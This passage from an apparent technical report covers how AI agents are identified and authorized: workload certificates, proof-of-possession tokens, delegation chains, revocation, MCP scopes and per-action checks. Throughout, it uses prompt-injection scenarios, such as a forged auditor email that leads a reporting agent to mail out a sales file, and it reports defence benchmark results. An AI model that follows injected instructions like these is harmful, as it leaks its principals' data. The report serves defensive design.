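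3. The helper checks the process. When the reporting agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is on the other end, looks up its account and container image, and compares them with the registered entry.
4. If they match, the reporting agent receives a private key and a certificate that links the key to its identifier. The certificate expires after an hour by default, and the helper replaces it well before then.
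5. The reporting agent connects to the sales database using mutual TLS, a form of encrypted connection in which both sides authenticate. Each presents a certificate, proves that it holds the matching private key, and checks that an authority it trusts signed the other's certificate.

In the third step, the helper accepts a local connection without a password, as OpenClaw did under the loopback exemption that let in strangers' messages. But the helper doesn't trust every local caller. The operating system identifies the calling process, so a request passed on by a proxy would show up as coming from the proxy.

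SPIRE gives each copy of an agent its own certificate and key, but copies that match the same registration entry get the same identifier. That identifier alone therefore can't distinguish the copies, although Otsuka and colleagues credit workload identity with distinguishing thousands of simultaneous instances of one agent. To tell the copies apart later, the company must log the individual certificates or put an instance name in each identifier.

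SPIRE may be unable to distinguish a sub-agent from its parent. Many agent programs create a sub-agent by starting another conversation with the model inside the same process. SPIRE checks processes, so it finds only one program and issues one identity. The parent program can label the sub-agent's requests, but a database receiving them has to trust that the labels are correct.

### Location as evidence about a host

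SPIRE's checks partly concern where a program runs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), includes the workload's placement among the facts a company may examine before issuing a credential, along with hardware evidence, measurements of the software and the state of its configuration. Access control therefore uses location again, but in a better form, as one piece of evidence among several.

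SPIRE gets evidence about the machine and the process from sources that can observe them, such as the cloud provider or the operating system. Its server issues a certificate only if the evidence matches the registration entry. The certificate works from any network. An intruder who plugs a laptop into the office network gets an internal address but no certificate.

The evidence is still only as trustworthy as the host. Someone with full control of a machine can give the helper false information and obtain certificates for any program registered to run there, but not for programs registered only on other machines.

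Where an agent runs also affects how well a company can check it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says cloud deployments are likely to offer stronger evidence because they can use security hardware and keep programs in separate containers. An agent on an employee's laptop often runs under the employee's own account, with the employee's credentials in nearby files. A company that checked the system account would then identify the employee instead of the agent, which is the confusion a separate identity was meant to end. NIST suggests running such agents in a hardened environment, such as a tightly controlled container, which would also give the company a distinct program to identify.

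### Tokens that only their owner can use

The certificate identifies the reporting agent, but services often also require an access token, because the token carries the permission. NIST notes that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an attacker may find them long after the agent has finished its work.

Unlike a bearer token, a proof-of-possession token works only with a private key. One widely used method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The agent creates a public key and a private key, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short message containing the request's method and address, the time and a unique number. The database verifies the signature and checks that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token. The private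 key never travels with the request, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't produce a valid signature.

The signed message has to change each time, or a thief could copy it along with the token and reuse both. The unique number lets the database reject a message it has already received, and the address lets the mail server reject a message meant for the sales database.

| What happens | Bearer token | Proof-of-possession token |
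|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the token from a log | Thief gets in | Thief is refused |
| A thief copies the token and the private key | Thief gets in | Thief gets in |
| A thief copies an entire signed request | Thief can reuse the token in it | Refused if the database remembers the unique number |
| Hostile text misleads the real agent | Agent gets in | Agent gets in |

Keeping the key in a security chip makes the second case much harder, since software can use the chip to produce signatures but can't copy the key out of it. An intruder who controls the machine could still obtain signatures while the intrusion lasts.

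Using SPIFFE doesn't guarantee this protection. Kasselman and colleagues point out that one of its credential formats, a signed token called a JWT-SVID, is itself a bearer credential. Its short lifetime limits the damage from theft but doesn't prevent theft. They also call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because such keys convey no identity, tend to last a long time and are hard to replace.

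Mutual TLS also proves possession of a key, but the proof covers only one connection. Many companies put a gateway in front of their databases, and the gateway ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one. The database then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. Signing each request avoids this problem, because the gateway can forward the agent's signature. Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe both methods and expect many companies to combine them.

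### A company directory for agents

SPIRE gives a running program a name, but it doesn't record which manager wanted the program or whether anyone still needs it. Companies keep such facts about employees in a directory. In May 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which adds records designed for agents to Entra ID, its widely used directory and sign-on service.

In the design Microsoft had documented by the end of 2025, every agent identity comes from a "blueprint", a record for a kind of agent. A company might have one blueprint for reporting agents and create separate identities from it for the sales, finance and personnel departments. Each identity has its own name, permissions and human sponsor, who is responsible for its purpose and decides whether it still needs access. The sponsor partly substitutes for the employment record that an agent lacks.

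The blueprint holds the credential, so the individual identities have no passwords or keys of their own. When the sales agent needs to read the database, its software authenticates as the blueprint and asks Entra for a token in the sales agent's name. An administrator can apply a sign-in policy to the blueprint to cover every agent created from it, or disable the blueprint to stop them all. Some systems accept only human users, so an agent identity can also have a paired user account, which can include a mailbox.

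This arrangement makes it easy to manage many agents, but a thief who obtains the blueprint's credential could request tokens for all three departments' agents. Microsoft recommends using a credential that its cloud manages and replaces automatically, so that no developer has to store a secret.

Of the four candidates, Entra Agent ID mainly identifies the configured agent. It doesn't identify the model, so the sales agent keeps the same identity when the company switches models. A thousand copies of the agent can share one identity, and the company needs additional records to tell them apart. A company could use Entra to manage ownership and permissions, and a system such as SPIRE to establish which program is running.

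A directory also covers only the organisation that runs it. Otsuka and colleagues find that commercial products for agent identity use incompatible credential formats and rely on different authorities. Large organisations can have the same problem internally. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its departments and agencies.

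### Identities without a central directory

Suppose the reporting agent needs charts from another company's agent. The two companies share no directory, so neither can look up the other's agent. Huang and colleagues propose solving this with decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials.

A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner controls through a cryptographic key, without a central authority to assign it. The name leads to a document containing the owner's public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the owner. A security auditor might sign a statement that the charting agent passed a test in September. The reporting agent's company would check the auditor's signature, then ask the charting agent to sign a fresh random number to prove that it controls the identifier in the statement.

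The case for this approach is strongest when agents belong to different organisations. Huang and colleagues argue that OAuth and SAML assume that both sides already trust some sign-on service, and that agents from different companies often lack one. An agent could also keep its identifier and its auditor's statement when it moves to another cloud provider. Huang and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove one fact, such as having passed the test, without revealing the rest of its record.

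Inside a single company, most of these benefits disappear. The sales database and the reporting agent both already trust the company's authority, and the company wants to cancel an agent's identity without the agent's cooperation. Verifiable credentials don't remove the need for an authority, because somebody has to decide whose signatures to trust. In the design by Huang and colleagues, a company's existing staff directory can supply facts for an agent's first credentials, such as the agent's owner and department. The company would then run a second system that depends on the directory.

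Huang and colleagues also argue that issuing and revoking tokens for thousands of short-lived agents would overwhelm traditional systems. This is a fair criticism of managing secrets by hand, but SPIFFE already automates short-lived certificates, and decentralised identifiers also need keys, documents and revocation. A corporate group with several directories after a merger has a better reason to consider decentralised identifiers, though SPIFFE also lets separate authorities agree to recognise each other's certificates.

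Other proposals fall between a company directory and full decentralisation. The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an early draft, describes competing registrars that would enrol agents. Agents anchored in security hardware would receive the highest level of trust, while software-only agents could join at a lower level.

A much weaker form of identification is already in use in Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that lets agents find and call one another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file written by its operator that lists the agent's name, skills, address and accepted kinds of authentication. A signature can show that nobody has altered the card since the signer approved it, but not that its contents are true. If a card describes a charting agent as "approved for financial data", the reporting agent has only the operator's claim to go on. Otsuka and colleagues note that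 A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorization to other protocols, so a company shouldn't treat the card as a credential.

### How far the standards have got

People who agree that agents need their own identities disagree about how much to build from scratch. Huang and colleagues think adapting existing protocols is not enough, and Otsuka and colleagues want a design from first principles. Kasselman and colleagues instead define an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools, and they combine SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards without inventing a new protocol. Several of them work for companies that sell identity products, including Okta and Ping Identity, which would benefit if existing standards prevailed. Kasselman and colleagues still have the better argument about authentication inside a company, because SPIFFE can already identify the program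 that contains the model.

Version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues appeared on 6 July 2026. By 9 September, according to the draft's IETF status page, the IETF working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change a good deal. Version 03 requires exactly one identifier for each agent but gives no rule for whether 1,000 copies count as one agent or 1,000. Its security section mostly refers readers to the standards that the draft combines.

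In NIST's concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked many of the questions that the awkward cases raise. They wanted to know which facts an agent's identity must include, whether those facts should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They limited the proposed project to agents inside enterprises and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Their list of candidate standards included SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM, but not decentralised identifiers.

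The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). One of them, astral100's *Re* (2026), asked NIST to add decentralised identifiers for open networks but agreed that the focus on enterprise standards met real needs. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the comments. It now invites comments on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

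In its August post, NIST drew on those comments and largely favoured existing standards. It called for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. It also acknowledged that consumer agents are harder to identify, since a shop can't easily distinguish a customer from an agent using the customer's password. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens on 15 September. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. As of November, a demonstration of agent identity with commercial products was still being planned.

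### What the checks leave out

All these methods verify facts about a program, its host or its owner, but not the text the model has read. If the company repeated every check just after the reporting agent read the supposed auditor's email, the agent would pass again, because its machine, account, container image and system prompt would be unchanged.

Kasselman and colleagues do include one rule aimed at hostile text, that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. The surrounding program keeps the private key and signs requests, so an outsider can't get the model to reveal the key. But the program signs whatever requests the model makes, including the one that sends the sales file to the supposed auditor.

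## Acting for someone else: delegation and its limits

The reporting agent's certificate identifies the program calling the sales database, but it doesn't give the agent the right to read the figures. The employee has that right and must delegate part of it to the agent. How the employee does this affects how much a hijacked agent can do and what the company can find out afterwards.

### What the log shows

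An agent impersonates an employee when it uses the employee's own credentials or a token that identifies only the employee. Under delegation, the agent has part of the employee's authority but stays identifiable as a separate actor. The mail server's log of the 10:42 theft would look different in the two cases:

| | Sender | Acting for | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Employee | (blank) | Sent sales file to outside address |
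| Delegation | Reporting agent | Employee | Sent sales file to outside address |

With only the first entry, an investigator would have no reason to suspect the agent.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020; RFC 8693) notes that an impersonation token can still have a narrow scope, a short life or a single permitted use. An agent impersonating an employee therefore doesn't have to get all of the employee's permissions. The problem with impersonation is that the service receiving the token can't tell that anyone but the employee is acting.

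### Exchanging one token for another

The standard by Jones and colleagues describes how a program can trade the tokens it has for a new one that suits a particular service. For the reporting agent, the exchange would go like this:

1. The employee signs in and authorizes the agent, which receives a token that identifies the employee. The token can include a "may act" field listing the agent as a program that may act for the employee.
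2. The agent sends this token to the company's authorization server as the "subject token". It adds an "actor token" that identifies the agent itself, and states which service it wants to use and with what scope.
3. The server validates both tokens and checks its policy, including the "may act" field.
4. The server issues a new token that identifies both the employee and the agent.
5. The agent presents the new token to the sales database.

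If the agent leaves out the actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both parties.

The database verifies the issuer's signature and decodes the token, which contains these fields:

| Field | Value here | What the database can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | The employee | Whose rights to look up |
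| Actor (`act`) | The reporting agent | Whether this program may use the database |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read third-quarter sales | Whether the grant covers this operation |
| Audience (`aud`) | The sales database | Whether the issuer meant the token for this service |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:50 | Whether the token is still valid |

The agent should get a separate token for the mail server because, under the standard, a single request for several scopes at several services asks for every scope at every service. If the agent requested "read" and "send" for both the database and the mail server, it would be asking to read mail as well as send it.

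An exchange does not link the old token to the new one. If the company revokes the token the employee first gave the agent, the database token may keep working until 10:50. Jones and colleagues allow companies to pass revocations on, but leave each system to arrange this.

### Three limits on every request

A service should allow a delegated request only if the user may do it, the agent may do it, and the grant for this task covers it. The effective permission is the intersection of the three sets:

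effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's grant

Suppose the employee can read all the sales tables and the customer list. The company lets the reporting agent read all the sales tables and the marketing budget, because the agent also writes reports for the marketing department. The grant for this task covers the third-quarter sales table and, by mistake, the marketing budget. The agent can read only the third-quarter sales table, because the employee isn't allowed to read the marketing budget.

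Without the first limit, the employee could get the marketing budget by asking the agent for it, which would make the agent a confused deputy. The agent's own limit matters when the grant is too broad. Even if the employee approved access to "everything I can read", the agent couldn't open the customer list.

The token doesn't contain all three sets. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) notes that an OAuth scope limits what an application may do for a user but doesn't define what that user may do. The database has to look up the employee's current rights itself, because if it checks only the scope, it will release the marketing budget.

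### Passing authority down a chain

The reporting agent may delegate part of its work to another agent, which may delegate again. Each grant must then be a subset of the one before it, so every later grant stays within the first, however long the chain becomes.

| Who receives the authority | May read | May send to | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee (own rights) | All sales tables | Anyone | While employed |
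| Reporting agent, from the employee | Third-quarter table | The manager | 11:00 |
| Charting agent, from the reporting agent | Third-quarter regional totals | Nobody | 10:30 |
| Mapping agent, from the charting agent | Northern region's total | Nobody | 10:15 |

If hostile text leads the mapping agent to request the whole third-quarter table, the request fails, even though the reporting agent two steps up could have made it. The charting agent also can't grant the mapping agent permission to send mail, because it doesn't have that permission itself. Ibrahim and Li also describe a limit on the number of delegation steps. A limit of one would stop the charting agent from bringing in the mapping agent, and a limit of zero would stop the reporting agent from delegating at all.

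In a token exchange, the authorization server can record the chain by nesting the earlier actors inside the current one. The mapping agent's token would list the mapping agent first, then the charting agent, then the reporting agent. But Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only" and forbid services to use them in access decisions, so the database can log the charting agent's involvement but can't refuse the request because of it. The authorization server has to enforce the narrowing of permissions when it issues each token. The standard suggests limited scopes and lifetimes but doesn't require each token to be narrower than the last.

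The subset rule also doesn't limit what several agents do together. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and gives two purchasing agents permission to buy one each. Neither exceeds its grant, but together they buy two. The company can prevent this with a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. Checking the remaining allowance and reserving it must be a single step, or both agents could reserve the same item. If a purchase request times out, the reservation must stay in place until someone confirms whether the purchase went through.

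### Tokens that can only get narrower

Asking an authorization server for every new token gives the company central control, but it takes time and requires a server that every agent can reach. South describes token formats that let an agent narrow its own token without contacting anyone. One of them, the macaroon, does this with a chain of codes computed by HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key.

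1. The sales database has a secret key, K. It issues a token with an identifier and the code s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).
2. The reporting agent wants to pass on less than it has. It adds the condition "third-quarter table only" and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, condition). It gives the charting agent the identifier, the condition and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
3. The charting agent adds "northern region only", computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, new condition), and gives the mapping agent everything except s₁.
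4. The mapping agent presents its token. The database starts from K, recomputes the codes in order, and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the request meets both conditions.

If the mapping agent deletes "northern region only", the token becomes invalid, and the agent can't make it valid again without s₁, which it never received. The agent can add conditions, but these only reduce what it can do. The database applies every condition in the list, so it never has to work out whether one scope is narrower than another.

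Only a service with the secret key used to issue a macaroon can check it, so the format suits a database that checks tokens it issued itself. Biscuits, a related format, use public-key signatures that other services can verify. Both are bearer tokens by default, so a thief who copies one can use it within its conditions.

The cryptography guarantees that a token's permissions can't be broadened, but someone still has to choose conditions that fit the task. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that combines macaroons with automatic matching of permissions to tasks. If a language model does the matching, it may leave the mapping agent with a permission it doesn't need, and the macaroon won't stop the agent from using it.

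### From one company to several

South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation describes a case within one company that existing OAuth standards already handle well. While an employee is present, an AI assistant queries the company's customer records, updates a project tracker and searches an internal knowledge base. All three systems trust the same sign-on service, and administrators control the scopes centrally.

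Work across companies is one of the cases in which South finds OAuth less adequate. Such work is hard partly because each service defines its own scopes. Suppose the charting agent belongs to a vendor whose service has a scope called "reports:view", and the company's database has one called "sales.read". Nobody can tell from the names whether the first is narrower. The vendor's scope might cover one chart, or every report a customer has uploaded. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that their framework leaves deciding which scopes are narrower to the people who write the policy for each field.

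A permission can also lose its limits when a system converts it into a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The company's policy records this correctly, but the system that issues the credential turns it into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then finds the credential valid and lets the agent write to anyone. To prevent this, the issuer has to include the recipient in the credential, or the company has to check the recipient before the request reaches the mail service.

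The names of the parties need a common format too. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the IETF, McGuinness (2026) finds that existing specifications provide parts such as the actor field but no consistent way to use them across token types. Two companies can therefore both support delegation and still be unable to interpret each other's tokens.

### Withdrawing a grant from a shared agent

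Suppose the charting agent works for both the sales department's reporting agent and the finance department's forecasting agent, and the sales department withdraws its grant. If the company cancels all access below that grant, the charting agent stops working for finance too. If the company cancels only the access it can see in its own systems, a mapping agent run by the vendor may keep its access.

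Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access. They draw each grant as an arrow from the agent that gives it to the agent that receives it. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. After someone withdraws an arrow e from the graph G, the agents that should lose authority are:

lost = reachable(G) − reachable(G without e)

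The charting agent still has a grant from finance, so it stays active. If sales had been its only source, both the charting agent and the vendor's mapping agent would lose authority. The company also has to assess simultaneous withdrawals together. If sales and finance withdraw at the same time and the company assesses each withdrawal separately, it will conclude both times that the other grant keeps the charting agent active, and will revoke nothing.

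Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 setups built with LangGraph, software for combining several agents, and ran each setup 20 times. In 13 setups, at least one agent had more than one parent. The rule preserved a shared agent's access in all 320 cases where the agent still had another valid grant, whereas cancelling everything below the withdrawn grant would have cut it off every time. In artificial networks of up to 2,000 agents, cancelling everything below the grant needlessly cut off about 6 to 80 agents on average, depending on the network's size and density.

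The rule assumes that either parent's grant is enough by itself, so it would be wrong for an agent that needs approval from both departments. A company also has to apply the rule to each permission separately, since the charting agent should keep access to finance's tables but lose access to the sales tables. But if sales withdrew its grant because somebody had stolen the agent's key, the company should cut the agent off completely, as Liu and colleagues accept.

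They leave open how quickly services are notified of a withdrawal. A service can apply the rule correctly to every withdrawal it has been notified of and still accept a grant that someone withdrew a minute ago. South considers revocation largely unsolved for tokens whose permissions agents narrow offline, because no central server has a list of the copies.

### Asking a user who has left

After the employee has gone home, a task may require something the original grant didn't cover. South's example is an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits, and finds that the promised signing bonus exceeds the company's limit. Someone with authority has to decide what to do, but nobody is at a browser to click through a consent screen.

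South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) for this kind of late approval. The agent sends the authorization server a request that identifies the person and includes a short message about the action, and the server passes the request to that person's phone. The agent then checks the server for an answer at intervals (poll), receives a notice that an answer is ready (ping), or receives the answer directly from the server (push).

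The message on the phone is useful only if it matches what the agent will do. If the language model writes it, hostile text could lead the model to describe a payment to an outsider as a routine refund. The program around the model should therefore build the message from the actual request, including the amount and the recipient.

Otsuka and colleagues object that CIBA can't keep up with the number of actions agents take. That is a good reason not to use it for every action, since people stop reading prompts that appear often. The objection is weaker when CIBA is used only for one unusual bonus, or for the reporting agent's single email.

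### Keeping secrets out of the agent's hands

Some services accept only a password or a fixed API key, which can't identify both a user and an agent. A company can keep such secrets in a credential vault, a separate system that stores them and controls their use. The safest kind never gives the secret to the agent. The agent sends the vault its request and its own token. The vault checks both, adds the API key, and forwards the request to the service. The agent receives only the result.

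Hostile text then can't make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never had it. The vault can also log the user and the agent behind each request, even though the old service records only the API key. The agent can use its workload identity to authenticate to the vault. Otsuka and colleagues note that HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used product, added direct support for SPIFFE identities in version 1.21.

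A hijacked agent can still ask the vault to use the key. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation and the vault executes the operation only if it matches. If the employee approved an email to the manager, the agent couldn't use that approval to write to someone else. The design is less flexible, because the agent has to know the exact operation before the user can approve it.

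### What the Model Context Protocol grants

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which South describes as the most widely adopted standard for connecting language models to outside data and software. A company puts an MCP server in front of a system such as its sales database, and the server offers the agent tools. One tool might read figures, another export the customer list, and a third delete records.

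Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (version dated 28 July 2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over the web should follow rules based on OAuth. The agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for another server. The token therefore covers a whole server by default, including, in this case, the tool that deletes records.

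A server can set narrower limits by defining scopes and checking them for each tool. It might require "sales:read" for reading and "sales:delete" for deleting. If a request lacks the necessary scope, the server should refuse it and list the scopes required. The agent's software can then ask for a new token, which may require the user's approval. But if the server's developers defined one scope for everything, the user can't grant narrower access.

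The process for adding scopes also makes it harder to narrow an agent's permissions. When the agent's software asks for more, it is supposed to request its old scopes together with the new ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need again. An agent that once needed to delete a record can therefore keep that permission for the rest of its work. WorkOS, which sells sign-on software, adds that the process covers only scopes and doesn't establish how recently a person proved they were present.

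Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application. The MCP server usually has to contact another system, and the specification forbids it from passing on the agent's token. In October 2025, South found that the connection to this other system often relied on custom arrangements. If the server uses one powerful database account for everybody, the database can't apply each employee's own access rights, and the server could become a confused deputy.

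In companies, employees also had to approve each server separately. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves this decision to the company's sign-on service. An administrator approves a server once, and employees find it connected when they first sign in. The extension became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), and Model Context Protocol lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among the extension's adopters.

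The extension also helps with work across companies. Agentic AI Foundation describes how an agent trades the employee's identity token for a signed grant from the company's sign-on service, where an administrator can approve access and map the scopes. The agent then exchanges this grant for an access token at the outside service's authorization server. The outside service keeps control of its own permissions. Atlassian's version, which was in private beta when announced, checks the company's grant and then issues its own scoped token.

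Central approval spares employees repeated consent screens and gives the company one place to withdraw access. But the administrator decides which servers a whole workforce may use before anyone knows what task an agent will be given. That decision can set the outer limit of the agent's rights, while a task that needs only the third-quarter report still requires its own, narrower grant.

### Checking delegation at the moment of use

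Ibrahim and Li, two researchers at Huawei, want tokens to record relationships, such as which employee has delegated to which agent, instead of a fixed list of permissions. A fixed list can't reflect changes after the server issues the token, such as the employee moving to another job. Their framework adds the relationships from tokens to a graph of users, agents, delegations and documents, and a central service checks the graph on every request. An agent can open a document only if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation and a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may open that document. When the company deletes one delegation, every agent that depended on it loses access at the next check.

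In their main example, a planning agent gives one programming agent permission to read a design document and another permission to change the code. The document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to the live system. The reading agent can't carry out the instruction because it has no permission to change code, but it could repeat it to the planning agent, which could pass it to the agent that does have permission. Giving the agents separate permissions makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

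Ibrahim and Li prove that adding their framework leaves people's existing access unchanged, and that every permitted agent request traces back to a person with the necessary right. They tested its speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest case. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without the framework, because a minority of checks became much slower. The relationship data was changing during the framework's tests but not during the baseline, which made the comparison somewhat unfavourable to the framework.

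These delays would be acceptable for most office work. The evaluation did not include real agents or attacks, so it shows that the checks are fast enough but leaves open whether companies would write the right delegations. The design also assumes a central service that every agent can reach, which suits one company better than several.

### An agent in a group chat

South describes a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The CFO can read salary data, but most of the channel's members can't. If the agent uses the CFO's rights, it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel without breaking any rule that the database checks.

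Suppose the channel has three members. The CFO can open salaries, the budget and sales totals. A sales manager can open the budget and sales totals, and a contractor can open only sales totals. The manager asks the agent why costs rose in the third quarter. If the agent used the manager's rights instead of the CFO's, the salaries would be protected, but the contractor would still see the budget in the answer.

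The agent avoids both disclosures if it reads only what every member may read. Here that leaves only the sales totals, which aren't enough to answer the question. The problem gets worse as the channel grows. If each of ten members could open a random 90% of the company's documents, only about 35% would be open to all ten. Colleagues' rights overlap more than that, but adding a single contractor can still remove most of what the agent could use. In that case, the agent could reply to the manager privately, using the manager's own rights.

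Requests to change something need a different rule. If the manager asks the agent to correct a budget figure, the agent should check whether the manager may edit the budget, not whether the contractor may. The other members' rights matter only for what the agent writes in the channel.

Ibrahim and Li's check, as published, doesn't settle this case because it tests whether someone with the right to a document has delegated to the agent, but not whether that person is making the request. If the CFO and the contractor have both delegated to the same agent, a request from the contractor could open the salary file under the CFO's delegation. A separate agent identity for each user would prevent that, but then the agent would no longer be shared.

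The agent's memory can also defeat the intersection. If the agent discussed salaries with the CFO in private and kept the conversation, it can repeat the figures in the channel without querying the database. The company therefore has to keep the two conversations separate, or control what the agent posts as well as what it reads.

For most channels, the simplest arrangement is to give the channel its own agent, with access only to documents that every member may open. Whenever someone joins, the company has to review that access and the agent's earlier answers, because a new member can often scroll back and read those answers.

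## Deciding on each action separately

A delegated token sets an agent's permissions before the agent starts work, so it has to allow everything the task might require. If the reporting agent's token lets it send mail for the employee, the mail server accepts messages to both the manager and the supposed auditor. With per-action authorization, the company decides on each operation when the agent attempts it. The company checks whether this agent may send this file to this address, and checks again for the next message.

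BeyondCorp already checked every request, but mainly to decide whether the user and device were allowed to use an application. Per-action authorization also depends on the operation, the data and the recipient.

### Google's Beyond Zero

In May 2026, Valente and Zalewski set out Beyond Zero, Google's plan for moving beyond BeyondCorp. They reject BeyondCorp's assumptions that requesters are human, that they act at human speed, and that an application is the right boundary for trust. Permission to use Google Drive, for example, covers both a lunch menu and a merger plan unless another control distinguishes between them.

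Beyond Zero has two layers. The "floor" is a set of fixed rules that a company can check in advance, such as a rule that only people with a relevant assignment may open the most sensitive documents. The "ceiling" uses AI models to look for unusual or risky behaviour that the fixed rules allow.

Having a model study every request at length would slow everyone down, so Beyond Zero does most of its reasoning beforehand. Models read personnel records, project data and documents, and turn them into short facts that the system can look up quickly. The facts cover who is asking (including the person in charge of an agent), how sensitive each document is, and what people are working on. For example, a fact might record that an employee currently needs data only about customers A, B and C. Slower analysis continues in the background and can detect patterns across many actions, such as someone opening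 500% more files than their colleagues.

The system can allow a request, refuse it or issue a challenge, which requires more evidence. A challenge might require the user to explain why they need a file, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. A containment is a longer-lasting restriction that removes some or all of a user's access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, but others stay until the security team has investigated, perhaps by interviewing the user and their manager.

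The SalesGenie example, in which a sales agent tries to open a strategy document, shows how these parts fit together:

1. A salesperson who handles only financial-services customers in the Northeast gives SalesGenie a task, and the agent tries to open the document in Google Drive.
2. A BeyondCorp check allows the request because the certificates and identities are valid.
3. Beyond Zero looks up its prepared facts. The document has the highest sensitivity level, and normally only the strategy and finance teams open it. The salesperson also has a raised risk score after several recent attempts to reach material unrelated to their work.
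4. A rule requires a valid work assignment for documents at this level. The salesperson has none, so the system issues two challenges. The salesperson must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and must then get approval from the team that owns it.
5. A slower analysis examines the salesperson's other recent actions and may find signs that they are trying to take data out of the company. If the challenges also fail, the system contains the salesperson.

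In the fourth step, a fixed rule stops the agent. The models mainly helped earlier, by labelling the document and recording the assignment. An ordinary list of permitted readers could also have stopped SalesGenie if someone had kept the list short. Valente and Zalewski consider such lists too coarse. Their approach has the clearest advantage when a document has been shared too widely and nobody has noticed.

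The 10:42 theft would be harder to stop. The sales employee has a good reason to use the sales file, so a rule about work assignments would let the reporting agent read it. Beyond Zero would have to catch the email instead. Valente and Zalewski suggest asking a person who emails data to a personal account to justify it, then having a model compare the justification with the document. The hijacked agent could answer that an auditor had requested the file, so the system has to ask the employee, as it does in the SalesGenie example.

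Valente and Zalewski present a design but report no error rates. They envision thousands of decisions a second, so even a low error rate could matter. At 1,000 decisions a second, one needless challenge per 10,000 requests would add up to 8,640 a day. Researchers have measured several narrower approaches, though mostly on artificial tasks.

### Rules for each tool call

When an agent calls a tool such as "send email", it supplies arguments such as a recipient and a message. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks the tool's name and arguments against a list of rules before each call. For the reporting agent, it would work like this:

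1. A language model reads the employee's request and writes the first rules. They let the agent read third-quarter sales, search the inbox and send mail to the manager's address.
2. A conventional program compares each call with the rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. After each result, the model can propose new rules. If a region's figures are missing, it might propose letting the agent read a particular spreadsheet.
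4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow nothing extra, they take effect at once. Otherwise someone has to approve them.

New rules take effect automatically only if the current rules already allow every call that the new ones would. The supposed auditor's email might lead the model to propose a rule allowing the auditor's address, but the solver would detect the extra permission and send the proposal for approval.

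Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. In the 2026 version of their paper, Progent with GPT-4o reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the number of completed tasks about the same. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on that benchmark used attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

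These tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every proposed expansion, so the solver's warnings had no effect. The 1.0% therefore depends largely on the model that wrote the rules not being fooled. When people reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed reviewers with strong security awareness. Real users may do much worse, since the testers who reviewed Claude Code commands refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Progent does interrupt people less often, because only 6% of its rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

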